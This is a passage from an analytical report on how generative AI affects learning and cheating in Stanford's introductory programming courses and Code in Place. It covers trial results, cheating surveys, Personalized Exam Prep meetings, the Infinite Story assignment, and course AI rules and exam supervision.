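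Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test, where the others averaged 56.3%, and 5.1 points higher a week later. About two-thirds of those with access used it. Dividing the 6.7-point gain by that share, as in the Code in Place study, gives a gain of 10 points for those who used AI. This estimate is more reliable than the Code in Place one because almost 97% of students came back for the second session, with no sign that access to AI affected who returned.

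The results seem to have depended on how students used AI. Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of the AI users as working with it, mainly to get explanations, and 32% as having it do the work. The first group kept their test gains a week later. The second group wrote better essays while they had AI, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it. But students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. The gains also tended to be larger for students with higher grades and admissions-test scores. If that holds elsewhere, giving everyone the same chatbot could widen gaps between students.

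Learning facts about carbon capture in half an hour is different from learning to program, which takes weeks of practice. Contractor and Reyes cited an experiment closer to programming education by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software engineers who used an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Contractor and Reyes also calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations across 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. Students often learned less when AI could do the practice for them, and more when it was designed to coach them.

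GPT-4's age is another reason for caution about the 2023 trial. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, detected no difference in learning effects between model versions, including ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but it didn't cover the much stronger models students can use now. A better model may explain loops more clearly, but it can also finish more of a beginner's coursework, so it still matters whether students ask for an explanation or an answer.

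### Chatbot design and the 71,000 applications

Nie and colleagues thought that their tool's separate page and introductory warning might have affected the results. Sierra Wang, Piech and two co-authors studied chatbot design in Code in Place in a 2025 paper, *The Effects of Chatbot Placement, Personification, and Functionality*. As its title indicates, the paper covers where a chatbot appears, whether it has a persona and what it can do. In an earlier plan published by Stanford HAI (2024), Wang proposed a randomised trial of four chatbot conditions in Code in Place. One chatbot would resemble ChatGPT but have instructions not to reveal answers, and another would also draw on information about the student and the course. Wang listed the possible harms as lower motivation, weaker social skills and learned helplessness, the habit of giving up when help isn't available. Piech raised worries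 similar to the first two in his essay about AI tutors.

Piech sounded more cheerful about motivation when he spoke to Stanford GSE in December 2025. "I was nervous," he said of the arrival of generative AI. News stories were predicting that programming jobs would disappear, so the Code in Place team prepared for a smaller class. Instead, 71,000 people applied, twice as many as before. He also described Stanford students who could produce ten times as much with AI once they had learned the core principles. One, a well-known conductor who had taken a probability class, was working on a recorded orchestra that would slow down when a learner needed to concentrate on the notes.

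The applications are good evidence that talk of AI taking programmers' jobs did not destroy interest in learning to code. They don't contradict the trial, which measured how an offer of AI affected people who had already joined. But they can't show how many people would have finished the course or what they would have learned. Stanford Digital Education puts enrolment at some 10,000 students each spring, so most of the 71,000 applicants probably never started. Even among active students in the 2023 trial who were never offered GPT-4, only about half completed the homework in the sixth week.

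## Cheating, assessment and the design of introductory programming courses

On the December 2025 podcast, co-host Denise Pope asked Piech about cheating, which she said computer science professors often worry about. He talked mostly about human contact rather than catching cheaters. He told Stanford GSE that his students were meeting one-on-one every week, and that in Code in Place "the special sauce is that we have a human mentor". He found it ironic that, after years of work on AI for education, he was "putting my money in the human touch".

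Piech said this was "not just about plagiarism", because some students are lonely and want a mentor. He didn't explain how the meetings would reduce plagiarism, but the other guest, the Stanford psychologist Judith Fan, described a version that shows how they could. Students in her statistics course take quizzes at home with any resources they like. Every Friday they meet a teaching assistant (TA) and answer a random question from a quiz they have already taken. Copying the quiz answers helps a student little unless they also learn how to work them out. The TA can ask why a step works, which a finished answer doesn't always show. The higher retention after TeachNow sessions suggests that a regular meeting may also keep a struggling student going.

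Piech may have been speaking loosely when he said "every week." That term he was teaching CS109, Stanford's probability course for computer scientists. According to the course page, *CS109* (2025), students met one-on-one with a TA for 15 minutes before the midterm and again before the final, and also had small-group sections.

### How much students cheat

Pope, not Piech, made the panel's claim that cheating had not increased. She co-founded Challenge Success, a nonprofit that surveys American high-school students. She said that 70% to 80% reported some form of cheating before ChatGPT, and that the rate stayed about the same afterwards, although many more now used AI to cheat. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), she had given a slightly lower range, with 60% to 70% reporting that they had cheated in the previous month. The surveys are anonymous,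 and they ask about specific acts, such as copying material word for word, because students may not agree on what counts as cheating.

These figures are less reassuring than they sound because they count students who cheated at least once. Someone who used to copy one homework a month and now gives all of it to a chatbot counts the same in both surveys. The figures also cover high schools, not university programming courses, where a chatbot can often complete the whole assignment. Pope's colleague Victor Lee warned in 2023 that the pattern might change as students got used to the technology. In May 2026, *Stanford education experts put AI into perspective* (Kubota, 2026) reported that Lee's research still found a change in how students cheat but not in how many do.

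Theo Baker, a member of Stanford's class of 2026, gave a much darker account in a New York Times essay. According to The Decoder's *A Stanford student reflects on his ChatGPT class*, he argued that AI had turned an existing culture of dishonesty into the default. He described classmates signing pledges that they hadn't used ChatGPT with it open in the next browser tab. In a campus survey, 49% of 849 computer science majors said they would rather cheat on an exam than fail it. Baker also blamed incentives, arguing that students saw entry-level programming jobs disappearing while classmates got rich from AI start-ups, and began to treat their education as an afterthought.

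One student's anecdotes can't show how common cheating is, and the survey asked students what they would prefer to do, not what they had done. Baker's explanation is still a problem for Piech's answer. Pope's research suggests that students cheat less when they feel they belong and find purpose in their classes, which is a good argument for mentors, but a student who thinks the course no longer matters could like their mentor and still paste in the homework. Piech called the way students had approached AI "quite inspiring", but his examples came from office hours, which probably attract the most motivated students.

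Chris Gregg, who teaches computer science at Stanford, said in The Stanford Daily's *A new wave of education* (2026), "I can't trust anything that happens outside my eyeballs." In CS106B, the course after CS106A, students who used AI on assignments did worse on tests than those who didn't. AI may have kept them from learning, or weaker students may have been more likely to use it. Gregg also said fewer students were coming to the helper hours for the two courses, perhaps partly because of AI. If so, offering human help isn't enough, since the students who rely most on chatbots may be the least likely to turn up.

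### Personalized Exam Prep

The one-on-one meetings in CS109, called Personalized Exam Prep (PEP), are required. Before a written exam, a TA talks one student through some problems, without an LLM, and gives personal feedback. *Personalized Exam Prep (PEP)* (Cochran and Piech, 2026) describes the use of these meetings in two offerings of a second-year computer science course with 300 students. The team built its own software to run the meetings at this scale.

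The paper's title calls the meetings "no-stakes", but attending PEP counted towards participation in the winter 2026 version of CS109, taught by Piech's frequent co-author Juliette Woodrow. Participation made up 20% of the grade, problem sets 30% and exams 50%, according to Stanford's *Syllabus* (2025).

With PEP, a student who let ChatGPT do the problem sets can find out a week before the exam that they can't solve such problems alone. They lose no marks by finding out, and still have some time to learn. PEP doesn't try to establish who wrote their homework. This seems a sensible way to treat over-reliance, because students may not realise how little they have learned, and an accusation of cheating wouldn't teach them the material.

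Cochran and Piech reported positive feedback from students and effects on metacognition, or students' awareness of their own thinking and learning. They also examined how well performance in the meetings predicted exam scores, and found that the meetings helped instructors see how the course was going. None of these outcomes measures cheating. To find out whether PEP makes students do more of their own homework, researchers would have to compare similar classes with and without it.

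Fifteen-minute meetings with 300 students would take 75 hours before every exam, or about seven hours for each of the eleven TAs on the winter 2026 syllabus. That is manageable twice a term. Holding the meetings weekly would take 75 hours a week, on top of grading problem sets.

Oral exams have the same difficulty. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews earlier work in computing courses, including oral exams that TAs gave to classes of hundreds. Students across demographic groups had positive experiences, and their stress fell after the first exam. But examiners had to work more hours as enrolment grew, and they had to follow a script to stay consistent. The paper proposes a chat-based exam run by two LLM agents. This might solve the problem of examiners' hours, but it would remove the mentor Piech thinks students need. On the podcast, Schwartz mentioned someone who had built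 a bot with the teacher's face to give oral exams, and Fan called it "terrifying".

Piech would rather find more people to help students. When Pope asked how he kept a human touch with thousands of students, Piech said they could meet peer mentors, slightly older students who might be future leaders of the field. Code in Place extends the idea to volunteers around the world. In September 2026, Piech announced a second course in the same style, Probability for AI, and wondered on his web page whether it would break the record for the most teachers in one class.

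Using volunteers is a good way to cut the cost of mentoring, but it works less well for grading. A volunteer in an ungraded course can admit that a student is lost without harming them, but a peer who decides whether someone passes needs training, a script and some distance from the student. PEP mostly avoids this problem because the TA's judgment doesn't affect the grade. Small groups are another compromise. By autumn 2026, when Gregg was teaching CS109, the course had replaced its large sections with three-person tutorials, according to Stanford's *CS109* (2026). A class of 300 would need 100 tutorials for everyone to attend one, instead of 300 individual meetings.

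### Assessment by teaching and on paper

In *Learners Teaching Novices*, Malik, Woodrow and Piech (2024) had learners show their understanding of introductory programming by tutoring people who knew less. They called this a formative assessment, one meant to help students learn, and considered it naturally difficult to cheat on. A novice's questions are hard to predict, and a tutor who has memorised a solution will struggle to explain it in another way. In an online session, though, the tutor could still consult a chatbot.

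Pencil-and-paper exams are a simpler defence. Keith Schwarz, another Stanford computer science lecturer, had already gone back to them when the student newspaper published *Scores of Stanford students used ChatGPT on final exams, survey suggests* (2023). In the newspaper's informal poll, about 17% of respondents said they had used ChatGPT on autumn assignments or exams, mostly for brainstorming and outlining, although ChatGPT had come out only near the end of that term. But a computer can't run code written on paper. Piech and three co-authors worked on this problem in *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education*, which, according to Piech, won a conference's award for the best undergraduate paper in 2024. Six years earlier, he and Gregg had published a computerised replacement for paper tests.

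### Infinite Story

Piech's second response is to teach students to build with AI. He told Stanford GSE that beginners once learned how to print text and read what a user typed, and now they also learn that "inside your program you can call ChatGPT". He designed an assignment around this idea, a choose-your-own-adventure game called Infinite Story, which students get near the end of CS106A.

The game stores its story in dictionaries, a Python structure that keeps values under named keys. Each scene is a dictionary with a description, a summary and a list of choices, and each choice contains the key of the scene it leads to. All the scenes sit inside a larger dictionary, along with an outline of the plot. In the summer 2026 handout, Piech, Sreenivas and colleagues, in *Assignment 4. Infinite Story*, had students build the game in stages:

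1. Search the story for dead ends, which are choices that lead to a scene nobody has written.
2. Write a function that prints a scene and its numbered choices.
3. Write another that keeps asking the player for a choice until they enter a valid number.
4. Join these in a loop that moves the player from scene to scene.
5. When the player reaches a dead end, ask ChatGPT for the missing scene.

For the last step, the student's program sends an OpenAI model a request containing the missing scene's key, the plot and an example scene. It turns the reply into a dictionary and adds it to the story, so that a player who comes back finds the same scene. The staff provide an example request and a function for showing pictures.

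ChatGPT therefore writes part of the story, while the student is supposed to write the program. The student still has to understand the nested dictionaries, because the new scene must have the same structure as the old ones. If ChatGPT's reply leaves out the list of choices, for instance, the function that prints scenes will fail.

Students then run a story set among engineers, in which ChatGPT names their co-workers, and look up where those names are common. The handout includes questions about whether the names are spread evenly across the world's population and what might go wrong if the same model evaluated job candidates. This is a good exercise for beginners because they can see a possible bias in output that their own program requested.

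The evidence that the assignment works is mostly a handful of favourable comments. *Infinite Story*, a page by Piech, Sreenivas and colleagues for other teachers, reports that students said they enjoyed it and that it helped them understand dictionaries. One called it "very empowering". The designers also acknowledged that the nested data intimidated many students at the start. Jed Rembold of Willamette University adapted the assignment for his course in *Project 5*, so at least one teacher elsewhere found it worth using. But nobody seems to have compared what students learn from it with what they learn from a similar game without ChatGPT.

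It also doesn't prevent cheating, since a chatbot could write the whole game. At most it makes students want to do the work themselves. Schwartz put his hopes in tasks of this kind, comparing them to a dinner party whose host wouldn't want to pass off restaurant food as home cooking. He admitted it would be a challenge "to get algebra in there".

Piech's remark that students can produce ten times as much with AI also rests on anecdotes, such as the one about the conductor's orchestra. He was repeating what students tell him, so the figure is best read as enthusiasm rather than a measurement. The condition that students learn the core principles first is more plausible. Gregg likewise said that programmers who use AI every day have the basic skills, and that companies such as Google won't hire people without them.

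### The course rules on AI

CS106A teaches students to write programs that call ChatGPT, but forbids them to have ChatGPT write the programs. Piech says he last taught the course in spring 2023, so its current rules are his colleagues'. Nick Parlante set out the autumn 2025 rules in Stanford's *CS106A Syllabus*, and Roberts, Schwarz and Szumlanski set out the summer 2026 rules in *CS106A and the Honor Code*. Piech taught CS109 in autumn 2025, and Stanford's undated page for that course, *Honor Code in CS109*, mentions GPT-4.

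| Course | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| CS106A, autumn 2025 | Asking AI for a two-line phrase; using it to explore lecture examples and section problems | Using AI to solve homework problems |
| CS106A, summer 2026 | Nothing on graded work | Using AI to create, modify or debug code for a grade, even if the student discloses it |
| CS109, undated | Asking an LLM to teach a concept or clarify a question | Asking it to solve a problem or help write up homework |

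The winter 2026 syllabus for CS109 also bars students from taking solutions from ChatGPT. Stanford lets instructors set their own policies, but its general guidance forbids students to substantially complete an assignment or exam with AI. Stanford (2025) repeated this guidance in a presentation for deans and department chairs. Code in Place doesn't appear to publish a comparable rule, apart from the warning in its 2023 trial not to ask the GPT-4 tool for assignment solutions.

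Parlante's reason for the ban is that CS106A students are still learning the variables, functions and loops that make up an AI's program, whereas someone who edits an AI's essay already knows what words mean and how sentences fit together. The summer 2026 rules also state that the effort is often more valuable than the product. Both arguments apply to beginners and become weaker as students advance.

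Mehran Sahami, who co-founded Code in Place and teaches CS106A, made a similar distinction in May 2026. He told Kubota that AI tools raise productivity, that employers expect graduates to use them, and that students will use them "even if they are 'banned'". He opposed forbidding AI until graduation, but he wanted students to learn the fundamentals before applying it to their projects. He said that by their final year they should be using AI on larger programs and know enough to check that the code does the right thing. His position is compatible with CS106A's ban as long as later courses lift it, and Gregg said that some final-year project courses explicitly allow AI. But if Sahami is right that students will use banned tools, some will also ignore CS106A's ten-week ban.

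The bans therefore do little about a problem raised in the 2021 report, that teachers can't easily tell a student's work from a model's. Students know which work must be their own, but teachers still have to find out whether it is. Both courses use software that compares submissions with one another and with solutions found online, including AI-generated ones, according to the CS106A rules. This software can find suspiciously similar programs, but a chatbot can write one that resembles nothing in the collection. The CS109 rules include a warning that LLMs leave statistical traces in their output. Lee was less confident about detection and told Spector that studies had found AI-detection software highly unreliable.

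Grading rules address the worry more directly. In autumn 2025 exams made up 60% of the CS106A grade and homework 35%, and students had to pass the final to pass the course. Parlante told them that the exam problems would closely resemble the homework, so copying was poor preparation. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) describes how staff of the second programming course at another university cut programming assignments from 45% of the grade to 25% and raised supervised tests from 35% to 55%. They let students retake each test to make the tests less daunting.

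These exams protect grades from cheating only if someone supervises them. Stanford's Honor Code, which dates from 1921, committed teachers to leaving students unsupervised as a sign of trust. CS109 joined a trial of supervised exams in winter 2026, and according to The Decoder, the university brought them back in April. Supervision lets teachers confirm who wrote an exam answer, but students can't build a week-long project in a three-hour exam. For such projects, where Piech and Sahami most want students to use AI, a teacher still has to ask the student how the program works.
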